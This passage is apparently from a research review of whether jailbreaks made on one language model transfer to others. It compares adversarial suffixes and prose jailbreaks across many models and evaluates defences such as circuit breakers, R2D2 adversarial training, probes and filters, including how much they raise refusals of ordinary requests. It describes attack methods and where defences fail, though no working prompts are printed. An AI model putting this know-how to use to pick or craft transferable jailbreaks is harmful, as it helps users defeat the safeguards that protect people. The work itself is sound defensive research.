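| One suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

A single suffix made four of the five models comply with between 29% and 47% of the requests, although all five had refused nearly everything without it. In the last row, the attacker had four tries per request, so those rates aren't comparable with the ones in the middle row. The attacker also had an advantage with PaLM 2, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight responses from it for each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

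Transfer varied a lot between targets, and the suffixes rarely worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, the source model, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The suffixes also worked on nearly every request for several open models. On one of these, Pythia-12B, a much simpler attack did equally well, so that result is weak evidence of the suffixes' effect.

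### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the claim on 13 open chat models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the 2025 journal version of their earlier paper. Six of the models, two each from Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, had gone through preference optimisation for safety. The other seven, which included Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had not.

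The researchers used the three sets of source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. They ran the search three times on each set, producing one suffix each time, and tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used in the search. This favours the attacker, because the suffix has to carry over to a new model but not to new requests. They used Llama Guard, a classifier, to label responses as harmful or harmless. On a sample of 256 responses, its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). As in the preprint, they measured success by how much the suffix raised the rate of harmful responses.

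The average rise was close to zero for all six preference-optimised models. In the preprint, Meade and colleagues reported exactly zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models. Results for the other seven models were mixed. Suffixes from two of the three source sets worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only on Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. They failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, even though it had not been preference-optimised.

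Meade and colleagues repeated the test with two other attacks, one of which, AutoDAN, produces fluent text instead of gibberish. Transfer was again inconsistent overall and particularly poor for the preference-optimised models, so the pattern didn't depend on one search method. In one check, AutoDAN jailbreaks made on Vicuna-7B got past Guanaco-7B 97.3% of the time and past Llama2-7B-Chat 0% of the time. AutoDAN's developers had reported 70.6% and 6.4% for the same two targets, also a large gap.

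Trying more sources didn't help the attacker much either. For a selection of targets, Meade and colleagues took the best result from 21 source sets, leaving out suffixes made on the target itself. Even the best source produced almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat or the Starling model they tested. Suffixes transferred well to Koala-7B and some other models that had only been fine-tuned. A rise of 20 percentage points is large for this attack, since most suffixes raised harmful responses by about 50 points or less even on the model they were made on.

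### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' 2023 experiment and got similar results on Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and two Vicuna models. Following the original procedure, they ran a shorter search for suffixes on 25 randomly chosen requests, tested the suffixes on 388 new requests, and used the best of three for each target. They also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, as the 2023 paper did. The suffixes had no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat, for which that paper gave no transfer result.

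The studies therefore differ mainly in which models they attacked. Most of the open models in the 2023 results had not gone through the kind of safety training that Llama 2 received, so tests on them were bound to overstate how generally attacks transfer.

Results from commercial models fit this account less well. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with preference optimisation, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give such results little weight because a company may have patched its model against known suffixes or added filters and hidden instructions. This is a good reason to doubt findings that a commercial model resists attacks, but a poor reason to doubt successful attacks, since all of those measures would normally make an attack less successful. GPT-3.5 therefore remains a counterexample to the claim that preference optimisation prevents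 transfer, though its link to Vicuna may make it unusual.

### Is preference optimisation what protects these models?

Meade and colleagues compared 13 existing models that differed in many ways besides their training method, so any of those differences could explain why six of them resisted the attacks. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

Meade and colleagues' fine-tuned models make it unlikely that the explanation for Llama 2 is its base model (the network before any chat training) or its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). They trained one version of the Llama2-7B base model to imitate the responses of Llama2-7B-Chat and another, Saferpaca-7B, on instructions that included examples of safe responses. Both versions had the same base model and tokenizer as Llama2-7B-Chat, and both seemed safe under ordinary testing. Without a suffix, the imitator gave harmful responses to 0.2%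 of requests on average across five test sets, and Saferpaca-7B to 2.1%.

Suffixes optimized directly on each model for 100 steps raised the rate of harmful responses by at least 40 percentage points on both fine-tuned versions but did not raise it on Llama2-7B-Chat. Suffixes made on other models also transferred well to Saferpaca-7B. A model can evidently learn to give the same refusals as Llama2-7B-Chat without becoming as hard to attack.

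A tokenizer mismatch doesn't reliably block transfer. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes worked on models that split the same text into completely different tokens. But suffixes made on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama2-13B-Chat, even though the two models share a tokenizer.

The system message, an instruction given before the conversation, may have affected how well the models resisted. Meade and colleagues ran the Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat models with a message telling them to avoid harmful content, while the messages for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT asked only for helpful or polite answers. The difference could help explain why OpenChat resisted without preference optimisation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma models resisted with no system message. The fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B were still vulnerable even though they had been trained with the protective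 message.

Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can correct the failures, is harder to rule out as an explanation. Several of the preference-optimised models had gone through extensive red-teaming. Their resistance may have come from the range of attacks their developers found and trained against, and a developer could use the same examples in ordinary fine-tuning.

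Only one pair of models differs solely in training method. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with fine-tuning and once with a form of preference optimisation. The two versions were about equally vulnerable to suffixes made on them, which is evidence that preference optimisation isn't sufficient by itself. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or had too little data, for the method to work properly. Their results fit the view that extensive safety training protects against transferred suffixes, but don't show which part of that training is responsible. A better test would be to train a larger base model with and without red-teaming data, using both methods each time.

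### How a suffix loses its effect on a new model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that a suffix works by making the source model give less weight to the harmful words in a request. Transferred suffixes fail, they argue, because they don't reduce that weight as much in the target model, which therefore refuses.

To measure distraction, they gave a model a request followed by the beginning of a sentence about the request's intent, then removed one token at a time and recorded how much the prediction for the next word changed. A token has a large share of the influence if removing it changes the prediction a lot. The table gives the shares for a request about building a bomb, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source and Llama-2-13B-Chat as the target. "Harmful words" means "bomb" and the verb before it. The written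 prompt is a jailbreak in ordinary prose.

| Input | Added text, source | Harmful words, source | Added text, target | Harmful words, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | none | 58% | none | 58% |
| Request with suffix | 63% | 15% | 35% | 26% |
| Request in written prompt | 67% | 21% | 43% | 36% |

On the source model, the suffix had most of the influence and reduced the harmful words' share from 58% to 15%. On the target model, the suffix's share was much smaller, and the harmful words regained some of theirs. The written prompt also lost influence on the target. Across a larger set of requests, however, the total change in influence between the two models was 28% smaller for written prompts than for suffixes, even though written prompts are much longer, which would tend to increase the total. The suffixes' influence therefore seems to be more specific to one model.

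Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The search keeps adjusting the suffix until it works on one network, so the result depends on details that other networks don't share, including the exact order of the tokens. When they swapped the two halves of the suffix, its share of the influence fell from 63% to 40% even on the source model.

The measurements also suggest that safety training concentrates influence on the harmful words in a request. In the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training, every word of the plain request had nearly the same influence, between 19% and 22%, whereas after chat training the harmful words had more influence than the rest. A jailbreak has to overcome this concentration again in each new model.

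The detailed figures for this explanation come from a single request, and influence on a prediction about intent may not be the same as influence on the decision to refuse. The explanation also doesn't show why suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat got past Vicuna-13B more than 90% of the time. Less distraction may be enough to make Vicuna comply, but Lin and colleagues' published example doesn't include it.

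### Jailbreaks written in ordinary prose

Written jailbreaks, such as role-play prompts, don't depend on an exact string of tokens, so they should transfer more evenly than suffixes if Lin and colleagues are right about overfitting. Their baseline tests support this. The table compares suffixes with written prompts from an automated method, both made on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each, it gives the share of responses without a stock refusal phrase, then GPT-3.5's average harmfulness score from 1 (harmless) to 5.

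| Target | Suffix | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% / 1.05 | 56.2% / 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7% / 1.05 | 67.3% / 2.42 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% / 3.23 | 79.6% / 1.89 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% / 1.80 | 85.6% / 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% / 1.53 | 72.1% / 1.77 |

The success of transferred suffixes varies greatly with the target model, while success rates for written prompts range only from 56% to 86%. Llama-2-13B-Chat refused almost every request with a suffix but fewer than half of those in a written prompt. Safety training that stops transferred suffixes can therefore leave a model vulnerable to transferred written prompts.

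The percentages exaggerate how vulnerable Llama-2-13B-Chat is. Its average harmfulness score under written prompts was 1.52, close to the minimum, so many of the responses without a refusal phrase must have been fairly harmless. A written prompt can also disguise a request so thoroughly that the model answers a different, innocent question. On Vicuna-13B, suffixes produced considerably more harmful responses than written prompts did.

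The published comparison doesn't subtract the rate at which models comply without an attack. The results also depend heavily on the choice of requests. The suffix attack's success rate against GPT-4 was 27.2% on this set and 87.0% on another. Lin and colleagues treat a test with only one query to the target as a separate, stricter setting, so the main figures may come from tests that allowed more than one attempt.

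Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied which models share weaknesses. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies, including role-play, to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 inputs. They then sampled ten responses to each input from 20 open models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families. For every pair of models, they tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

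They also measured how similarly the two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations in each model. If G is the set of all these links between prompts, the similarity of models A and B is

$$\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity would be one third, because each prompt would have 150 distinct neighbours across the two models.

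No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Because similarity was measured using only harmless prompts, it doesn't simply reflect two models refusing the same things. The finding is consistent with the suggestion that suffixes made on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses.

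Similarity between two models predicts which jailbreaks will transfer, but not how many. A model that resists 99% of jailbreaks could still fail on exactly the ones that are strongest on a similar model. Angell and colleagues also didn't compare kinds of safety training, so their results don't show whether preference optimisation helps.

*SoK* (2026) compared several attacks by developing jailbreak prompts on one model and testing them on others. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. The paper suggests that attacks transfer better when the source model is more capable or has better safety training than the target model. If so, weaker models would be at greater risk as attackers gain access to stronger ones.

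### How well do current models resist?

Newer models resist ready-made jailbreaks well. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for resistance to several kinds of jailbreak. Direct jailbreaks resemble transferred attacks because they don't change in response to the target. Adaptive jailbreaks revise their prompts based on the target's responses.

| Model | Direct jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks |
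|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.1 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| Grok 3 | 68.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |

For each company with two models in the table, the newer model did better on both tests. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 resisted nearly all direct jailbreaks but failed against most adaptive ones, so the first column can be a misleading measure of general safety. The direct scores may even overstate resistance to transferred jailbreaks, because developers can train against well-known jailbreaks, but an attacker can make a new one on another model.

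*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched later models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The searches tested each model directly and did not measure transfer. Still, direct attacks are usually at least as strong as transferred ones, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably resist most transferred jailbreaks of the same kind.

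Attacks hidden in images show a similar pattern. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), images made on a small open model raised GPT-5's rate of harmful responses from 24% to at most 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was lower with the images than without.

### Is it the model's training or a filter?

A commercial service can use a filter to block a jailbreak that its model would have answered. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of filter. One checks the request before the model sees it, which takes little compute but can miss a disguised request. The other checks the request and response together, so it has more evidence but must wait for the model to generate the whole response.

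Results for commercial models often don't show how much of the protection comes from such filters and how much from training. The Qwen3.5 scores are somewhat easier to interpret, because *aiXamine* distinguishes these models from those it reached through a company's interface. The high Qwen3.5 scores suggest that training alone can protect well against known jailbreaks.

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B-Chat with and without added defences. Without them, only 1.4% of transferred suffixes avoided a refusal, so the model's own training accounted for nearly all of the protection. Four added defences left the rate between 0% and 1.4%. For written prompts, they reduced it only from 56.2% to between 50.8% and 55.4%. One of the defences blocks text to which a small language model assigns a low probability, which works on gibberish but rarely on fluent prose.

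Cai and colleagues made jailbreaks on three large chat models and tried them on six very small models. Suffix attacks transferred up to 88% of the time to two of the small models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, but much less often to SmolLM2-135M, which has the same number of parameters as SmolLM-135M. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is. The experiment didn't measure how often the small models would have complied with the plain requests, so some of these successes may not be due to the jailbreaks.

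That uncertainty matters less for a filter, because it should block plain harmful requests too. The filter first sends each request to a small model, collects 20 draft responses and blocks the request if too many of them are harmful. With OPT-125M generating the drafts, it reduced the share of missed suffix attacks by 57% on average compared with Llama Guard 2 checking only the request. For AutoDAN's fluent jailbreaks, the reduction was only 7.7%. Both filters allowed 98% of harmless requests. The filter is part of the service that runs the model, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

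## Do circuit breakers and adversarial training add protection against transferred jailbreaks?

Circuit breakers and adversarial training can both add protection, but against different jailbreaks. When developers tested a model they had trained to withstand adversarial suffixes, it resisted every suffix made on other models, but prompts in ordinary prose, developed on GPT-4, still worked more than half the time. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of those prompts to 17.5% on one model and 2.1% on another.

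Meade and colleagues didn't test circuit breakers or adversarial training, and most other evaluations attack the defended model directly, so the evidence on transfer comes mainly from a few results in two large benchmark tables.

### How circuit breakers redirect harmful output

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* tests a technique called representation rerouting. It starts with two copies of a chat model. One stays frozen as a reference, while training adjusts a small number of weights added to the other. At each training step, both copies process harmful text from the circuit breaker set and ordinary conversations from the retain set.

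For the harmful text, the training compares the internal representations r of the two copies. The loss is their cosine similarity, or zero if the similarity is negative:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{original}},\, r_{\text{new}})\big)$$

Suppose the original representation is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.6, so the loss is 0.6. If training moves the new representation to (0, 1), the two are perpendicular and the loss is zero. Moving it further would not reduce the loss. The new representation should then be of little use for continuing the harmful text.

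For the ordinary conversations, the loss is the distance between the two representations, so any change is costly:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{new}}\|_2$$

The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step t of T, the total is

$$L = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Mistral-7B, α was 5 and T was 150, so the weight on rerouting fell from 5 to 2.5 while the weight on preserving ordinary behaviour rose from nearly 0 to 2.5. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

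Models that already refuse well need different training data, because a harmful request leads them towards a refusal rather than the harmful output that the training is meant to redirect. The developers therefore removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the responses. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

Circuit breakers have a plausible advantage against transferred jailbreaks. They are trained on the harmful text that a jailbreak has to produce, so the jailbreak's wording and the model it was developed on should matter less. In one test that supports this explanation, an attacker wrote the first words of a compliant answer for the model. Llama-3-8B then complied 84.9% of the time, but the version with circuit breakers complied only 3.3% of the time. The protection depends on the training data, and it was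 strongest for the categories of harm closest to the examples in the circuit breaker set.

### How R2D2 trains against suffixes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It applies the idea behind adversarial training for images, but the attacker changes a suffix instead of pixels.

The main obstacle to adversarial training is the time it takes to find attacks. Finding one suffix from scratch took about 20 minutes on a model with seven billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step, it improves eight of them slightly against the current model and then updates the model. It regularly replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

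Each attack x aims to make the model begin its answer with a particular compliant phrase. The loss has three parts:

$$L = -\log\big(1-p(\text{compliant phrase}\mid x)\big) - \log p(\text{refusal}\mid x) + L_{\text{chat}}$$

The first part penalises the model for making the compliant phrase likely. The penalty is about 2.3 when the phrase has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when it has a probability of 0.1. The second part rewards a fixed refusal. The third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

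Mazeika and colleagues made the resulting model, also called R2D2, by training the Mistral 7B base model to chat and to resist suffixes at the same time, rather than by adding adversarial training to an existing chat model. They suggest Zephyr 7B as the natural comparison because it has the same base model and similar chat training. But Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful, not to avoid harmful answers, so the comparison measures the combined effect of training against suffixes and teaching the model to refuse at all.

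### A new kind of attack or an attack from another model?

Researchers often say that a defence works against "unseen" attacks, meaning kinds of attack that they didn't use in training. Such attacks aren't necessarily transferred from another model. For example, a prose jailbreak counts as unseen for R2D2, which was trained against suffixes, even if someone developed the jailbreak on R2D2 itself. A suffix made on Vicuna and then used on R2D2 is a transferred attack, but of a kind that R2D2 was trained against.

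HarmBench includes enough attacks to separate the two. The table shows how often three models complied with 400 harmful requests. The transferred suffixes came from two Vicuna models and the two smaller Llama 2 chat models. The rewritten prompts came from TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewords a request based on the target's answers. The transferred version of TAP used GPT-4 as the target while developing the prompts.

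| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | about 66% | 14.2% | 2.8% |
| Suffix made on the model itself | 69.5% | 5.5% | 37.5% |
| Suffix made on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 22.1% |
| Rewritten prompt made on the model itself | 66.5% | 60.8% | 13.3% |
| Rewritten prompt made on GPT-4 | 69.3% | 54.3% | 16.3% |
| Human-written template | 66.0% | 13.6% | 2.2% |

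The kind of attack affected success against R2D2 much more than where the attack was developed. Rewritten prompts succeeded about 55 percentage points more often than suffixes, whether the attacks were developed on R2D2 or elsewhere. Developing an attack on R2D2 itself raised its success rate by only about six points.

Transferred suffixes made R2D2 safer than it was without an attack. Most of the requests it answered without a suffix came with supporting context, such as details about a person to be deceived. R2D2 complied with 48% of requests with such context when they had no suffix, and with none when they had a transferred suffix. It seems to have learned to refuse requests because they have a suffix. The same suffixes did work on Qwen 14B Chat, which wasn't among their source models, raising compliance from 16.5% to 38.8%.

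The human-written templates are fixed jailbreaks that people had shared online, with each harmful request inserted into them. They succeeded 66.0% of the time on Zephyr and 13.6% on R2D2, but each model complied about as often when given the requests without a template. The templates added nothing on either model, so the difference shows only that R2D2 refuses harmful requests more often than Zephyr does.

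Rewritten prompts from GPT-4 raised R2D2's compliance rate from 14.2% to 54.3%. They worked about as well on the two GPT-4 versions in the benchmark, succeeding 54.8% and 58.5% of the time.

A likely reason is that suffixes and templates leave the harmful request in plain words, while a rewritten prompt can disguise it. R2D2's training attacks were all requests followed by a suffix, so the model could succeed in training by recognising the request and ignoring the suffix. AutoDAN's results fit this explanation, since its jailbreaks are fluent but start from human-written templates, and they succeeded against R2D2 only 17.0% of the time.

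*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found similar limits when it applied R2D2 to three small models and trained them against a different attack. Average attack success fell from 58% to 10%, and AutoDAN and several suffix attacks almost stopped working. But two attacks that reword the request still succeeded about 20% of the time, and Crescendo, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, worked nearly as well as before. The study didn't measure transferred attacks separately, but it suggests that the limits don't come only from R2D2's original choice of base model or training attack.

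Conventional safety training can protect better than R2D2 against transferred prose. The developers of Llama 2 70B Chat used several rounds of human red-teaming, and prompts from GPT-4 succeeded against it only 16.3% of the time. Transferred suffixes succeeded more often, at 22.1%. That is well above the rates Meade and colleagues found for preference-optimised models, perhaps because two of the source models are also Llama 2 models and because attacks succeeded much more often on requests with supporting context.

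### How much circuit breakers reduce transfer

The circuit breakers paper compares its method with R2D2 on HarmBench. It adds circuit breakers to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, the GPT-4 prompts and human-written templates were made without using the defended model, while the other two attacks adapt to it. One of those two is PAIR, which, like TAP, uses a language model to reword requests.

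| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompt made on GPT-4 | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Human-written template | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Suffix made on the model | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR on the model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

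R2D2's figure for prompts made on GPT-4 is higher here than in the original benchmark (68.7% compared with 54.3%), probably because this comparison leaves out requests for copyrighted text, which rarely succeed. Differences like this make it risky to combine results from separate papers, though all the models in this table faced the same evaluation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

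Circuit breakers cut the success rate of transferred prompts by 68 percentage points on Mistral and 15 on Llama-3. Part of this reduction is not specific to jailbreaks, because circuit breakers also made both models refuse more plain requests.

Calculating the share of a model's refusals that the transferred prompts overcame is one way to separate the two effects. Without an attack, Mistral refused 42.2% of requests. The prompts raised compliance by 28.0 points, so they overcame about 66% of those refusals. This assumes that, with the prompts, the model still answered every request it would have answered without them.

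| Model | Refused without an attack | Refusals overcome by prompts made on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.2% | 66% |
| R2D2 | 83.5% | 63% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | 95.1% | 13% |
| Llama-3 | 87.6% | 6% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 98.8% | 1% |

By this measure, R2D2 refused twice as many plain requests as Mistral, but its refusals were about as easy to overcome with transferred prose as Mistral's. Circuit breakers made Mistral's refusals more common and much harder to overcome.

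The Llama-3 comparison is more useful to a developer who already has a well-trained model. The paper labels the original Mistral model "refusal trained", but Mazeika and colleagues note that its developers used no specific safety measures in training, so ordinary refusal training might have given Mistral much of the protection that circuit breakers added. Llama-3 already resisted most of the prompts made on GPT-4, which left fewer successful attacks for circuit breakers to prevent, but they still cut that number by nearly nine tenths.

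The human-written templates are a poor test of the defence on Llama-3 because they made the original model less likely to comply. It complied with 8.3% of requests in a template, compared with 12.4% of plain requests.

The transferred attacks may also not have been entirely new to the defence. The developers chose the training settings using fixed attacks from HarmBench's validation set. Those attacks used different requests from those in the final test, but the same methods may have produced some of them. A stricter test would use transferred jailbreaks developed after the settings were final.

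#### Detecting harmful output without changing it

The circuit-breaker experiments also included a simpler defence, a small classifier called a probe. It checks the model's representations as the model generates an answer, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it classifies any token as harmful. The model's weights stay the same. The developers set the probe's threshold so that it rejected about as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did.

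The better of two probes reduced the success rate of prompts made on GPT-4 from 85.8% to 26.2% on Mistral, while circuit breakers reduced it to 17.5%. On Llama-3, the probe reduced it from 17.4% to 6.2%, and circuit breakers reduced it to 2.1%. Recognising harmful output inside the model therefore provided most of the protection against these prompts, and rerouting added a smaller improvement.

The developers caution that nobody attacked the probes directly, and an attacker who knew about a probe might learn to avoid it. This is a serious limitation in a general defence, but it matters less against strictly transferred attacks, because an attacker who never tests a prompt on the target can't adapt it to the probe.

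### Adversarial training without a search for words

R2D2 takes a lot of compute because it searches for suffixes made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Latent adversarial training makes similar changes in later layers.

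Both methods can use the same two steps. Let f turn the text x into internal numbers, and let g turn those numbers into an answer. The attack finds the small change δ that makes a harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\ \text{harmful answer}\big)$$

The training then updates the model so that it refuses despite the change:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\ \text{refusal}\big)$$

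In continuous training, f is only the embedding lookup, while in latent training it also includes some of the model's layers. As with images, the perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that projected gradient descent, the method used for images, can find these changes quickly.

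The changed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real words, so training on them might not help against written jailbreaks. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, using five models with two to seven billion parameters. Continuous training substantially improved resistance to suffixes, AutoDAN and PAIR, and needed 299 times less computation than R2D2. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, though, so an attack that failed on all 40 could still have a true success rate of around 7%.

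*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by starting every method from the same chat model. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training alone, and 3.3% of the time when both continuous and latent adversarial training were added. The success rate of suffixes made on the model fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. The extra training also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%.

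These results suggest that adversarial training can protect against fluent text if the training attack isn't tied to a particular form of words. They don't directly measure transfer, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't include any attack developed on another model. Low success for PAIR also doesn't show that transferred attacks would fail. In HarmBench, prompts made on GPT-4 succeeded more often than PAIR on both the original Mistral and R2D2, even though PAIR could adapt to those models. The transferred prompts may have been better because HarmBench relied on GPT-4 for them and used the cheaper Mixtral model to guide PAIR.

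*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a later method that combines the two approaches by adding some written attacks to continuous training. It takes about as long to run as continuous training alone. If R2D2 was weak because it trained on only one form of attack, mixing attacks is a sensible response. Showing that MixAT also improves resistance to transferred prose attacks would require a test with prompts from other models.

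### What stronger direct attacks imply about transfer

In the original circuit-breaker tests, an attack that directly changes the model's embeddings succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. A later, stronger version succeeded against circuit-breaker models 100% of the time.

This result rules out the strongest claim for circuit breakers, that they remove a model's ability to produce harmful output, because someone with the weights can still elicit that output. But an attacker who changes embeddings has far more freedom than one who sends text to a company's chat service. The result doesn't show that any written prompt can do the same, let alone one developed on another model.

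PubDef, a defense for image classifiers, resisted transferred attacks well but failed completely against an attacker who had its weights. Circuit breakers could likewise be useful against transferred jailbreaks but offer little protection to a model whose weights are public. The 17.5% and 2.1% success rates hold for the prompts tested, but better transferred prompts could succeed more often.

As with image classifiers, a transferred attack can also show that a direct attack was too weak a test. R2D2 complied with 7.8% of requests under the direct suffix search, but with 68.7% under prompts made on GPT-4. The 7.8% therefore measures its resistance to suffixes, not to white-box attackers in general.

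However, R2D2's resistance to suffixes is probably real. Mazeika and colleagues found that the suffix search couldn't make the compliant phrase likely even after many steps. Misleading gradients could explain that result, but not why suffixes made on four other models also failed every time.

### The cost in refused ordinary requests

A model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a defence is only useful if the model still answers ordinary requests. The circuit-breaker developers tested this on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

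| Model | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.0% |
| R2D2 | 10.6% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% |

Circuit breakers nearly tripled Llama-3's refusals, though it still refused far less often than Claude 3 Opus. They protected Mistral more than they protected Llama-3, with smaller drawbacks.

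Even a small increase in refusals of ordinary requests can matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, including 1,000 jailbreaks like the prompts made on GPT-4. Adding circuit breakers to Llama-3 would stop about 153 jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed, but it would also cause about 40,000 more refusals of ordinary requests, or roughly 260 for each jailbreak stopped. For Mistral, there would be about 20 extra refusals per jailbreak stopped. This calculation understates the benefit because the defence would also stop other attacks and harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how much harm each successful jailbreak could do.

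R2D2 may reduce a model's usefulness more than its first evaluation suggested. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier tests had used the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. A real service uses the template for every message, and with it on, R2D2 often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data.

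The high refusal rate may not be inherent to training against suffixes. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to Llama2-7B-Chat, the model answered 93.8% of harmless requests written in a similar style to harmful ones. It answered 93.6% after refusal training alone and 96.2% after combined continuous and latent training, compared with 97.6% for the original model. The differences between the methods were small compared with the variation between training runs.

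## Do jailbreaks made on safety-trained language models spread further?

Some jailbreaks made on safety-trained language models do spread further, but the evidence doesn't show that safety training generally makes a model a better source of attacks. Few suffixes work on a resistant model. Those that do may transfer unusually well, as attacks made on slightly robust image classifiers do, but the main experiments don't isolate that effect. In the clearest case where suffixes from a resistant model transferred better, the target was also easier to jailbreak.

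### Two results that seem to conflict

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four chat models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 (one billion parameters), which the researchers describe as more aligned, worked better on Qwen 2.5 (three billion) than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated judge agreed with a human on 98.65% of 2,000 responses.

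Meade and colleagues got a less alarming result when they used their six preference-optimised models as sources. They made three suffixes on each model and three on each of three same-family pairs, then tried all 27 on their 13 chat models. None of the nine sources produced suffixes that transferred consistently. No suffix transferred to either Llama 2 chat model, even when it was made on the other one. The suffixes often barely worked on their own source, and those made on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful responses by only 4.0 percentage points on average.

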